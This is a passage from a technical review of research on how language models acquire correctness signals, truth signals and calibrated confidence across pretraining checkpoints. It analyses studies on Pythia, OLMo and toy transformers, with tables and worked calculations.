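| 1,000,000 | 0.773 | 0.723 |
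| 1,200,000 | 0.767 | 0.694 |
| 1,400,000 | 0.771 | 0.699 |

This looks like the early saturation that Tamoyan and colleagues describe, but the measurements start very late. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) lists step 8,000 of this model at 34 billion tokens, so step 200,000 comes after roughly 840 billion, about eighty times as many as the first trained checkpoint in the Pythia curve. The signal could have formed at any time before then.

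A flat AUC may also mean that the probe mostly detects how hard a question is. A probe trained at step 200,000 still had an average AUC of 0.751 on the final checkpoint. Liu, Lun and colleagues attribute this to a stable relationship between the model's activations and its success. A simpler explanation is that the questions that were hard at step 200,000 were still hard at the end of training.

Another of their experiments supports the simpler explanation. They added random noise to the parameters of the checkpoint at step 800,000. With the stronger noise, the model's average score fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe's prediction fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, less than a third as much. The AUC hardly changed, so the probe could still rank questions by their chance of success. But if the probe were a good measure of self-knowledge, its prediction should have fallen further when the model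 got worse.

The tasks also differ from plain factual recall. Even the MMLU prompts include the possible answers and an instruction to think step by step. At step 800,000, a linear probe did much worse than the small transformer, with an average AUC of 0.581. That probe averages the predictions from every layer, including uninformative ones, so the result doesn't rule out a stronger linear signal at a single layer. The study has no curve of the model's accuracy to compare with the AUCs.

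### Studies that come close to measuring both

No study published up to early December 2026 appears to plot a correctness signal and recall accuracy on the same facts across pretraining checkpoints. The closest studies each lack part of this comparison. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) describes probes on Pythia models of all sizes, but one tests entity familiarity (whether a name is real or invented), and another tests whether the model is about to write something specific or generic. Davidson and colleagues follow invented facts through training, but they measure whether a model can verify an answer, not whether a signal is present before it answers.

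*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) has a more useful design because it compares a probe with the model's output on the same trials at different Pythia checkpoints. But the correct answer is a label given in the prompt, so the task tests the use of context, not recall of stored facts.

For each trial that Pythia-1.4B got wrong, the researchers checked whether the probe's first choice among six candidates was correct, and whether the model gave the correct candidate at least a one-in-six probability, the level of chance. Among the errors where the probe was right, the number with a model probability below chance rose from 64 to 147 over training, and the number at or above chance rose from 11 to 78.

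So the activations increasingly contained the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. The model was also leaning towards the right answer in only some of these cases. The saved data do not identify individual trials, so they cannot show whether the model later got these same trials right. The researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, which could account for some of the change.

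Researchers could use Pythia's existing checkpoints to run a version of this experiment with stored facts. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses another public set of checkpoints, from OLMo-2 1B, with one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000.

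## Do models learn to separate true from false before or after they learn the facts?

A truth signal, unlike a correctness signal, could be detectable before a model recalls any facts. Ravfogel and colleagues' theory of how such a signal could form predicts that a model first stores facts and only later separates true statements from false ones. Small models trained on artificial data did this. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the two stages overlapped so much that their order depends on how one interprets the probe's starting level.

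### Why a model might keep track of truth

Pretraining rewards only next-token prediction, so a model should learn to separate true from false only if doing so helps prediction or is a by-product of something that does. Ravfogel and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to also say that the Earth is flat. A model whose activations mark the first claim as false can give "flat" a higher probability.

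The idea builds on the "persona hypothesis" of *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), in which models group authors who share features and use the groups to tell true statements from false ones. Those features could include style, such as an encyclopedia's formal tone. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a truth signal can form without any such cues, when the model can rely only on its stored facts.

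As evidence for co-occurrence in real text, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the labelled events were false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

This is weaker support than it seems. The labels record whether the article says an event happened, not whether the article is correct. For example, "The minister did not resign" can be a true sentence about an event that didn't happen. The figures show that events that didn't happen cluster together, which is little evidence that false claims do.

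### What is one bit of truth worth?

To study the hypothesis in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, then another subject and attribute. One text might be "France, Paris, Churchill, British", where "France" stands for "the capital city of France" and "Churchill" for "Churchill's nationality". Each subject has one correct attribute.

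A hidden variable determines whether a text is true. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the list of attributes. The hidden variable is not part of the model's input, but it can be inferred from the first pair. For example, a text that starts with "France, Rome" is false, so the attribute that follows "Churchill" could be any on the list.

Suppose there are 512 attributes, 99% of texts are true, and a model has memorised all the facts. If it does not use the first pair, its best strategy is to give "British" a probability of about 99% and spread the remaining 1% over the whole list. Its loss on a true text is then about 0.014 bits. On a false text, the attribute that comes next usually has a probability of about 0.01/512, so the loss is about 15.6 bits.

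A model that detects that the text is false would instead give every attribute a probability of 1/512, for a loss of 9 bits. This saves 6.6 bits, but only on the one text in a hundred that is false. Averaged over all texts, including the tiny saving on the true ones, the gain is about 0.08 bits.

For a very long list of attributes, the average gain is exactly the binary entropy of ρ:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

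The gain from a truth signal is largest, at 1 bit, when half of all texts are true. It falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are true and to zero when all are. If most of the text in a real corpus is true, a truth signal would reduce loss only slightly, and only on the predictions that depend on it.

The gain also requires that the model has already learned some facts. A model that hasn't connected France with Paris can't tell that "France, Rome" is false, and one that hasn't connected Churchill with "British" has no strong prediction to weaken. The theory therefore predicts that a model stores each fact before it can detect false versions of that fact. A truth signal could still appear before the model has learned all its facts.

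### How a stored fact cancels out

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a network could compute the signal. They studied a transformer with one attention layer, no feed-forward layers and 20 subjects. Its attention is fixed, with each position attending equally to all the tokens up to that point. Each token has its own coordinate in the vectors, which makes it possible to see what the network has learned.

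After training, the attention layer turns each token into a combination of two parts. One part concerns the subject, and the other raises or lowers the prediction of an attribute. If all the parts have strength 1, then:

- "France" contributes −[France] + [predict Paris]
- "Paris" contributes +[France] − [predict Paris]
- "Rome" contributes +[Italy] − [predict Rome]

The stored fact cancels against a matching attribute but not against a wrong one. The contributions of "France" and "Paris" add up to zero, while the four parts contributed by "France" and "Rome" do not cancel and add up to a vector of length 2.

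The cancellation doesn't have to be perfect. If the subject's two parts have strengths α₁ and β₁, and the attribute's have α₂ and β₂, then the squared length of the sum is greater for a false pair than for a true one by

2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂

which is positive whenever all four strengths are.

So false pairs produce longer vectors. A linear probe cannot detect this difference in length directly, because its score is a weighted sum of the vector's components. Together, the true pairs "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" contain the same parts as the false pairs "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so the scores of the true pairs must add up to the same total as the scores of the false pairs. The probe therefore can't score both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it.

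Normalisation solves this problem. Transformers regularly rescale their vectors to a standard length. In the toy model, the vector at the attribute consists of half the sum above (because attention averages over two tokens), a vector of length 1 for the token itself, and another of length 1 for its position. For a true pair, the sum is zero, so the whole vector has length √2. For a false pair, half the sum has length 1, so the whole vector has length √3.

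Before normalisation, the position part is the same for true and false pairs. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 shrinks it to 1/√2 (0.71) for a true pair and 1/√3 (0.58) for a false one. A probe that uses only this part, with a cut-off at about 0.64, would separate every true pair from every false one.

The same rescaling lowers the loss by adjusting the model's confidence. After a true pair, the vector contains little besides the prediction of "British" for Churchill, so normalisation leaves that prediction strong. After "France, Rome", the leftover prediction of "Paris" is similar in strength to the prediction of "British", so the model spreads its probability more widely.

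During training, the link from each subject to its attribute forms first, and the parts that cancel it form later. Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified version of the model, two large training steps on the first attribute followed by one on the second are enough to produce the whole structure. The proof supports this order but is no reason to expect a long delay between the two stages.

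With fixed attention, the cancelling structure also appears when every training text is true, even though detecting false texts would not improve the model's predictions. But when Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn its own attention and trained it only on true texts, no truth signal emerged. Their analysis suggests that the model learns to attend only to the current subject and so loses access to the earlier pair. False texts may therefore matter mainly because they train the model to keep attending to earlier text.

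### Facts after 1,000 batches, truth after 7,500

The main experiment used a more realistic version of this model, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and no fixed parts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained it for 50,000 batches of 128 texts, 99% of them true, and repeated the run with five random starting points. During training, they also trained linear probes on equal numbers of true and false texts to tell the two apart at the second subject, where the model is about to predict the last token.

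The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. By then, it predicted the correct attribute in more than 99% of true texts. It also gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 in false texts, where that attribute almost never appears. The truth signal emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the model's misplaced confidence in false texts fell at about the same time.

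In this setting, recall clearly came first. For thousands of batches, the model had nearly perfect recall but no usable truth signal. The long plateau that Zucchet and colleagues found before recall did not appear here, probably because there were so few facts that each subject had appeared about 500 times by batch 1,000.

False texts are much rarer than true ones. The model has seen only about 1,300 of them by batch 1,000 and about 9,600 by batch 7,500. Their rarity and the small improvement in loss help explain the delay. When Ravfogel and colleagues raised the share of true texts, the signal took longer to appear, though it still emerged when 99.9% of texts were true. The ratio of 7,500 to 1,000 depends on the mix of true and false texts, so we shouldn't expect the same ratio in ordinary pretraining.

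The order was the same in models with two and three layers, but the computation could differ. In four of five runs with three layers, the model detected a false pair at the first attribute and then copied the result to the second subject. The one-layer model had to gather the evidence directly at the second subject. The probes succeeded there only after normalisation, as the theory predicts.

### From tokens to sentences

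Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small but otherwise standard transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as where a person works or which language they speak. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute from the same relation, then joined sentences in pairs that were either both true or both false. Again, 99% of the pairs were true. Each model learned only one relation.

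The models first memorised the facts, then developed a truth signal, and became less certain after false sentences. By the end, a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. Memorisation took about the same time in all the runs, but the time needed to lower confidence on false sentences varied much more.

The order is less clear in a one-layer model, where the probe's performance rose early, dipped, and then rose again. Ravfogel and colleagues plotted about 17,500 steps, averaging over five random starting points. If the truth signal arrived with the later rise, it came well after the facts. But the early rise means that some information about truth was already there, at least for a while. A study with only a few checkpoints could easily catch one rise and miss the other.

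These experiments show that the two phases do not depend on the artificial language or the stripped-down network. But the researchers built the co-occurrence that the theory requires into the training data, so the results are not evidence that ordinary text has it.

### When a falsehood is as common as the truth

The theory also assumes that false attributes are random, though Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that false versions of real facts are far from random. A popular misconception, for example, may appear in training text as often as the correction.

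In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much this matters. He trained small transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

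When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for them. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, and 49.3% among solutions of equal length, so the model had essentially no preference for correct solutions. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution, for which the share was 55.6%.

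Krestnikov measured probabilities and did not look for a truth signal in the activations, but the result shows a case the theory leaves out. If a model has stored both "Paris" and an equally common wrong answer for the same subject, it is unclear which of them should cancel. A truth signal of the kind Ravfogel and colleagues describe would mark agreement with the most common answer, so probes would find that it matches truth only where the most common answer is true.

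### The Pythia-6.9B checkpoints

Some of the theory's predictions hold in large models. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which language a person speaks. The model assigned the correct language a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a vector from the average "false" activation to the average "true" one tended to raise that probability again, which suggests that the model uses the distinction between true and false when it predicts.

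Llama 3 8B was fully trained, so these tests reveal nothing about timing. For that, Ravfogel and colleagues turned to Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt joined four statements from CounterFact, and everything before the final statement was either entirely true or entirely false. They took three measurements at 15 checkpoints:

- recall, the share of final statements for which the model's most probable next token was correct
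- the AUC of a linear probe trained to tell whether the preceding statements were true or false
- the entropy gap, or how much more widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens after false statements than after true ones

Nine of the checkpoints show the overall course:

| Training step | Recall | Probe AUC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
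| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 | 0.217 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 | 0.421 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.818 | 0.479 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

At step 1,000, the model recalls almost none of the facts, the AUC is below chance, and the entropy gap is close to zero. By step 3,000, all three have changed. There is no stretch of training in which the model recalls nearly all the facts but the probe cannot separate true from false. The results include no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 3,000, although EleutherAI published one at step 2,000, so they cannot show which measurement changed first.

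Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases, with a jump in recall followed by a slower, steadier rise in the entropy gap. They acknowledge that the phases overlap, because the probe and the entropy gap both improve before recall levels off. They attribute this to Pythia being trained on new facts throughout, whereas the small models were trained on all their facts from the start.

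A model could plausibly store each fact before it develops a truth signal for that fact. It could then have a truth signal for the facts it learned early while it is still learning others, so average recall and average probe accuracy would rise together. The averages cannot confirm this order. Researchers would need to test the probe separately on statements whose facts the model does and does not yet recall.

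### Which of them reached halfway first?

We can compare curves on different scales by finding when each has covered half the distance from its starting value to its final value. Recall starts at 0% and ends at 87.5%, so its halfway point is 43.75%. It reaches this level at about step 5,100, or 10.7 billion tokens, as estimated by linear interpolation between the neighbouring checkpoints.

Whether the probe learns to separate true from false before or after recall depends on the starting value used to calculate the halfway point of its rise in AUC. With the natural starting value of chance, 0.5, the halfway point is 0.666, which the probe reaches near step 9,600, well after recall. If the starting value is instead the AUC measured at step 0, 0.383, the halfway point is 0.607, which the probe reaches near step 3,700, before recall.

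The same calculation for 90% of the rise, based on all 15 checkpoints, gives a different picture again:

| Measurement | Step at half the rise | Step at 90% of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 5,100 | 66,000 |
| Probe AUC, floor 0.5 | 9,600 | 58,000 |
| Probe AUC, floor 0.383 | 3,700 | 53,000 |
| Entropy gap | 8,100 | 96,000 |

Even with a floor of 0.5, the probe reaches the halfway mark later than recall but the 90% mark earlier. Only the entropy gap, which measures how the model's predictions respond to false context, reaches both marks later than recall. The evidence for a slow second phase in Pythia therefore comes mainly from the entropy gap rather than the probe.

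The floor should be near 0.5, because an untrained network has no information about truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) supports this. Four kinds of probe were trained on statements about animals, using a Llama 3.1 8B with random parameters. Their AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the trained model. The Pythia experiment used a different model and different statements, but this test gives no reason to think a value as low as 0.383 is normal.

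An AUC that far below 0.5 may come from a small test set, or it could come from the way the prompts are built. Each final statement appears once after true context and once after false context. If one version is in the probe's training data and the other is in its test data, a probe that has learned to recognise the final statement will mislabel the test version. This would push the AUC below 0.5 when there is no real signal to learn. It might also lower the scores at the next few checkpoints, in which case the true halfway point would come before step 9,600.

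The estimate is also fragile because the AUC barely changes between steps 5,000 and 10,000, so a small shift in the halfway level moves the crossing by thousands of steps. The AUC dropped to 0.783 at step 130,000 and recovered to 0.831 by the end of training. If training had stopped at the drop, the probe would have reached halfway near step 4,800 and recall would have reached halfway near step 4,900, even with a floor of 0.5. These results come from a single training run, without error bars, and are compatible with either order.

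The design of the prompts gives one reason to think the truth signal lags behind factual recall. Each prompt has three statements before the final one, either all true or all false, so the model could classify the whole context by correctly recognising one of them. At step 5,000, the model recalled 43.5% of the facts. If it knew each of the three with that probability, independently, it would know at least one in about 82% of prompts. The probe's AUC at this step was only 0.648, so the model apparently knew enough to support a much better truth signal than the probe could find. This calculation is rough, because recalling a fact at the end of a prompt is not the same as knowing the earlier statements, and a probe trained on more examples might have done better.

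The mechanism also seems to differ in Pythia. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the linear separation there. Instead, the signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present their toy model as one possible route to a truth signal and expect large networks to use others. This weakens the theory's prediction about order too, which comes partly from how the toy model computes the signal. The more general point remains that a network must have stored a fact before it can compare a statement with it.

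### True context is not a correct answer

The Pythia probe detects whether the statements the model has just read are true, not whether the model's next answer will be right. However, false context makes correct answers less likely in this experiment, so a probe that detects it would predict errors somewhat better than chance.

But the connection comes from the prompts, which include an earlier statement that is true or false. The prompt "The director of the movie Inception is" has no such statement, yet the model can still complete it correctly or incorrectly. A signal about the truth of the context can't predict correctness in these cases, which are the ones that matter for factual self-knowledge. The Pythia results thus compare recall with a truth signal on related material, and do not show when a correctness signal forms.

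The truth of a statement and the truth of its context are also hard to separate. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how truth probes respond to the sentences before a statement. The probes generally responded to supporting and contradicting sentences, as they should, but often also to context irrelevant to the statement's truth. A rising AUC on statements in context could therefore come partly from better use of the context and partly from more knowledge of the facts.

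In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) avoid this problem by testing single statements. They took facts from Wikidata and made false versions by swapping in an answer true of someone else. For example, Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false version puts him in the Marine Corps. Both answers are plausible and occur as true answers elsewhere, so a probe can't succeed just by spotting unusual words. They trained linear probes on a million such statements at several checkpoints of OLMo 3.

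The 7-billion-parameter model's AUC was 0.714 after 10,000 steps and 0.849 at the end of the main stage of pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model's AUC was 0.823 after 15,000 steps and 0.897 at the end of that stage. The smaller model's first tested checkpoint came after about 42 billion tokens, less than 1% of its training. By then, its AUC had risen about 60% of the way from chance to its value at the end of the stage.

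The truth signal continued to improve over trillions of tokens, and again in the later stages of training, reaching 0.889 and 0.928 in the released base models. Pythia showed a similar early rise followed by a long, slow improvement. But Wu and Wei did not report recall at these checkpoints, so their results don't show whether the models learned the facts first.

A probe can also improve steadily while the model's judgments of harder statements remain unstable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo 3 checkpoints with labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims. They then tested the checkpoints on common misconceptions and on claims that sound false but are true, such as "a day on Mercury is longer than its year". A model that judged claims by how true they sound would do badly on this test.

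Performance jumped up and down between checkpoints, even late in training, while scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable. In a separate arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 81% to 0% and recovered to 82% within about 40 billion tokens. A single further training step barely changed the results, so the jumps don't seem to come from random variation between steps. The drop in Pythia's AUC at step 130,000 might likewise be a real change in the model rather than just a measurement error.

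Wen and colleagues measured the model's answers, so its activations may have separated true from false more reliably than its answers did. Their test still points to a gap in most probe studies. In simple datasets, true statements usually also sound true, because their words often occur together in the training text. An early truth signal on such statements could reflect these word associations, which a model can learn well before it can recall the fact.

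## Does confidence become calibrated before answers become accurate?

Researchers have to train a probe on a model's activations to find a correctness signal or a truth signal. Confidence is easier to measure because researchers can read it directly from the model's output, as the probability the model gives to its answer. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers.

On ordinary text, Pythia-1.4B became well calibrated very early in pretraining, but its accuracy kept rising long afterwards. However, a model can be perfectly calibrated without any information about which of its answers are right, so early calibration is weak evidence of early self-knowledge.

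### How researchers measure calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all the bins.

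Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right (75%). It gives the other 40 answers 30% confidence and gets 12 of them right (30%). Its confidence is 15 points too high in the first group and matches its accuracy in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the earlier example, which is right 10% of the time and always 10% confident, has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5, which is chance level.

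Rescaling a model's confidence can also improve ECE without improving AUC. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) rescaled the confidence of OLMo 3 7B on trivia questions without reversing the order of any two answers by confidence. ECE fell from 0.069 to less than 0.02, while AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.884.

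ECE also depends on accuracy, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy, or 0.9 when it gets 10% right and 0.2 when it gets 80% right. Its ECE would fall during training just because its recall improved.

An untrained Pythia network spreads its probability almost evenly over about 50,000 tokens. It has almost no confidence in its top choice and is almost never right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) should be close to zero. ECE could therefore start low, rise when the model begins to make confident guesses, and fall again as the guesses improve. A study whose first checkpoint comes after the rise would show only the fall.

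Researchers also have to calculate ECE separately for each checkpoint. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that always reports 60% confidence but is right 50% of the time at one checkpoint and 70% at another. Its ECE is 0.1 at each checkpoint, but zero if researchers pool the answers from both.

### Calibration without knowledge

A language model could be calibrated even if it ignored the text it was given. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a model that always predicts each token at its overall frequency. If "the" makes up 5% of a corpus, the model always gives "the" a probability of 5%, and "the" is the next token 5% of the time.

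What this model lacks is information, and its loss reflects that. The average loss has three parts:

L = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q) + E[KL(c(q) ‖ q)]

Here X is the preceding text, Y is the next token and q is the model's prediction. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect predictor. The second is the information in the preceding text that the model does not use. The third is the calibration error, which compares q with c(q), the actual frequencies of the next tokens when the model predicts q.

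A model that cannot name the director of *Inception* has a large second term for that prompt, however well calibrated it is. In finished models, the calibration term seems to be small on ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the predictions of 45 public models, including ten from the Pythia family, to correct their calibration. The adjustment lowered the loss on new text by less than 0.34%. This reduction is a minimum estimate of the calibration term, since a more flexible adjustment might lower the loss further.

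Calibration must come before recall in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with fictional biographies. During the long plateau, the model predicts attributes from their overall frequencies, so it is calibrated on the people in its training data before it can recall where any of them studied. Its confidence is the same for everyone, so its AUC would be about 0.5.

### Pythia's confidence during pretraining

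The most direct evidence about calibration during pretraining comes from *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which measured accuracy and ECE in all eight sizes of Pythia and at checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The checkpoints were at steps 256 and 512, at each doubling from 2,000 to 128,000, and at step 143,000.

The first of the three tests was to predict a token at a random position in held-out text from the Pile, the corpus Pythia was trained on. The second was to predict the first token of an entity's name in T-REx, a dataset of Wikipedia text with the entities marked. Each of these two tests had 100,000 examples. The third was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with five sample questions in each prompt.

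On ordinary text, accuracy and calibration both improved very early. ECE then stayed low for the rest of training while accuracy kept rising. Model size made little difference, and even the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had an ECE below 0.1.

For entity names, by contrast, accuracy at steps 256 and 512 was almost zero at every level of confidence. Later checkpoints and larger models were more accurate and better calibrated. Taken at face value, this means that the model's confidence about facts was not calibrated before it began to recall them.

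The model must have learned to make its early confident errors, because a network with random parameters would have very little confidence in any token, and its ECE would be low. Zhu and colleagues instead attribute these early failures to parameters that were still close to their random starting values.

The design of the test could explain why predictions like "the" count as errors. If the model gives "the" a 30% probability after "She was born in", and "the" follows in 30% of such cases across Wikipedia, the prediction is calibrated. But the test includes only the cases where an entity's name follows, and in those "the" is almost always wrong. A calibrated model would therefore look overconfident because the test positions were selected by what came next. As the model learned to anticipate names, its accuracy and ECE would both improve, even if it had been calibrated on the full text from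 the start.

The test is also an imperfect measure of factual recall, since an article about Paris will mention Paris repeatedly and the model can copy the name from earlier in the text. No checkpoint falls between steps 512 and 2,000, when much of the change seems to have happened. Recall in Pythia-6.9B rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so this period probably matters most for determining whether recall or calibration develops first.

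On MMLU, accuracy barely improved during training and stayed only slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing. But ECE fell during training, except for a rise at step 143,000. Larger models had steadily lower ECE, and their confidence was lower and less varied. Zhu and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the larger models are "more aware of their own capability".

A less interesting explanation is that when a model is right about a quarter of the time whatever its confidence, ECE mostly measures how far that confidence is from 25%. A model that gave every answer 25% confidence would score almost perfectly without distinguishing between questions at all. Zhu and colleagues did not report an AUC, which would show whether the larger models did better than this. The late rise in ECE may also be unimportant. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting, but a small general increase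 in confidence would also raise ECE, and the rise appears at only one checkpoint of one run.

ECE can also fall during pretraining on data that contain no facts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports this in models trained on strings from artificial grammars.

### Why training might correct confidence

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens and never measures its confidence in its answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) offers an explanation for why calibration might develop anyway.

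Their theory concerns whole answers, and the same answer can be written in different tokens, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". To measure confidence, they sample 50 answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and take the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 name Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

Suppose the model is right on only 60% of the questions for which its confidence is 70%. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of the largest group to 60% and raising the others in proportion. The part of the loss that depends on whether the largest group is correct would fall from

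−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

to

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

This gives an improvement of about 0.023 per question without the model learning any new facts. The argument is that pretraining is likely to produce such an easy improvement.

The improvement is easy only if the network can estimate, before it has written anything, how likely it is to end up with a given answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so it cannot directly lower the probability of every answer that names Paris. It has to adjust the probabilities of the first token, which might be "Paris", "It" or "The", according to how likely each opening is to lead to Paris.

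The estimate is a kind of self-knowledge, but it concerns what the model will write, not whether the answer will be right. If the model is calibrated, the probability that it will answer "Paris" is also, on average, the probability that "Paris" is correct.

The argument has three steps, and only one of them has a complete proof:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss | Proved |
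| Pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can estimate the distribution of its own answers | Proof that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment, but not that training would find it |

The first step applies to the data on which the model's loss is measured, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only on questions that resemble the pretraining text. They would not expect it on TruthfulQA, for example, which is built around common misconceptions.

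Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simpler version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare the total probability of these texts under the model with their total in the training data. If the totals differ, rescaling the model's probabilities for the whole set would lower the loss, so training has not reached a local minimum. They also note that a model with no knowledge of the language could pass this test by giving every text the same probability.

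### Base models, instruction tuning and chain of thought

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. One of the factual datasets, SimpleQA, consists of questions chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's earlier models.

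Base models, which have only gone through pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence, even on SimpleQA. Across base models, accuracy did not correlate with calibration error, and most models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated. High accuracy is evidently not necessary for calibration. But these comparisons are between finished models, and a small finished model may differ in many ways from an early checkpoint of a large one.

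Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow users' requests, were often less well calibrated and tended to be overconfident. In one comparison based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version then trained on preferences between responses. This fits the theory, because pretraining and fine-tuning on examples reward accurate probabilities, while preference training does not.

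Base models also became miscalibrated on mathematics, in this case underconfident, when they reasoned step by step before answering (chain of thought). A model might reach the same answer in 30 of 50 attempts, for a confidence of 60%, even though such majority answers were almost always right. The theory allows for this because the model often can't predict which answer it will reach until it has done the reasoning.

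In the most direct test of the condition, researchers trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. Calibration was worse where the add-on predicted badly, which happened with chain-of-thought answers and when the smallest model answered mathematics questions in full sentences. An early checkpoint might have the same weakness as the smallest model.

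A model that is well calibrated on short answers can still be miscalibrated when it writes longer text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compares the uncertainty in a model's own text with its loss on human text. The mismatch grows as the text gets longer, at a similar rate in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Better accuracy does not always bring better calibration. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that during fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a similar problem in image classifiers, which developers often keep training for accuracy after the loss on new examples has started to rise. Developers watch that loss closely in pretraining, so accuracy is less likely to improve while calibration worsens.

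### What the theory implies about timing

Nakkiran and colleagues compared models of different sizes but did not test a model at different pretraining checkpoints. Any prediction about timing is therefore an inference from their theory.

The theory requires that a model can estimate its own answers and that training has corrected the easy errors in its confidence, but not that the answers are accurate. The first condition is easiest to meet when the model knows almost nothing, because it can then make the same spread of guesses for every question of the same type. Calibration should therefore be possible very early in training, as it was during the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues observed.

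What happens once recall begins is harder to predict. The model should now be confident in some answers but not others, and its confidence might be wrong for a while until training corrects it. Learning a fact can reduce loss far more than correcting confidence does. If the probability of the right university rises from 1/200 to 90%, the loss on that prediction falls from 5.3 to 0.1, compared with a reduction of 0.023 from correcting confidence in the example above. But the same correction to confidence may apply to thousands of questions, so the model has many more opportunities to learn it. The theory describes a model with no easy improvements left, and does not predict how quickly a model in the middle of training will reach that point.

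If a calibrated model is more confident in some answers than others, the more confident answers must be right more often, so the AUC of its confidence must be above 0.5. If a model learned some facts before others and stayed calibrated, its output confidence would therefore start to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A simple calculation suggests how quickly this could happen. Imagine 1,000 questions about where people studied. For the people it has learned about, the model gives its answer 90% confidence. For everyone else it gives 0.5%, and it is calibrated at both levels:

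| People learned | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2.3% | 0 | 0.89 |
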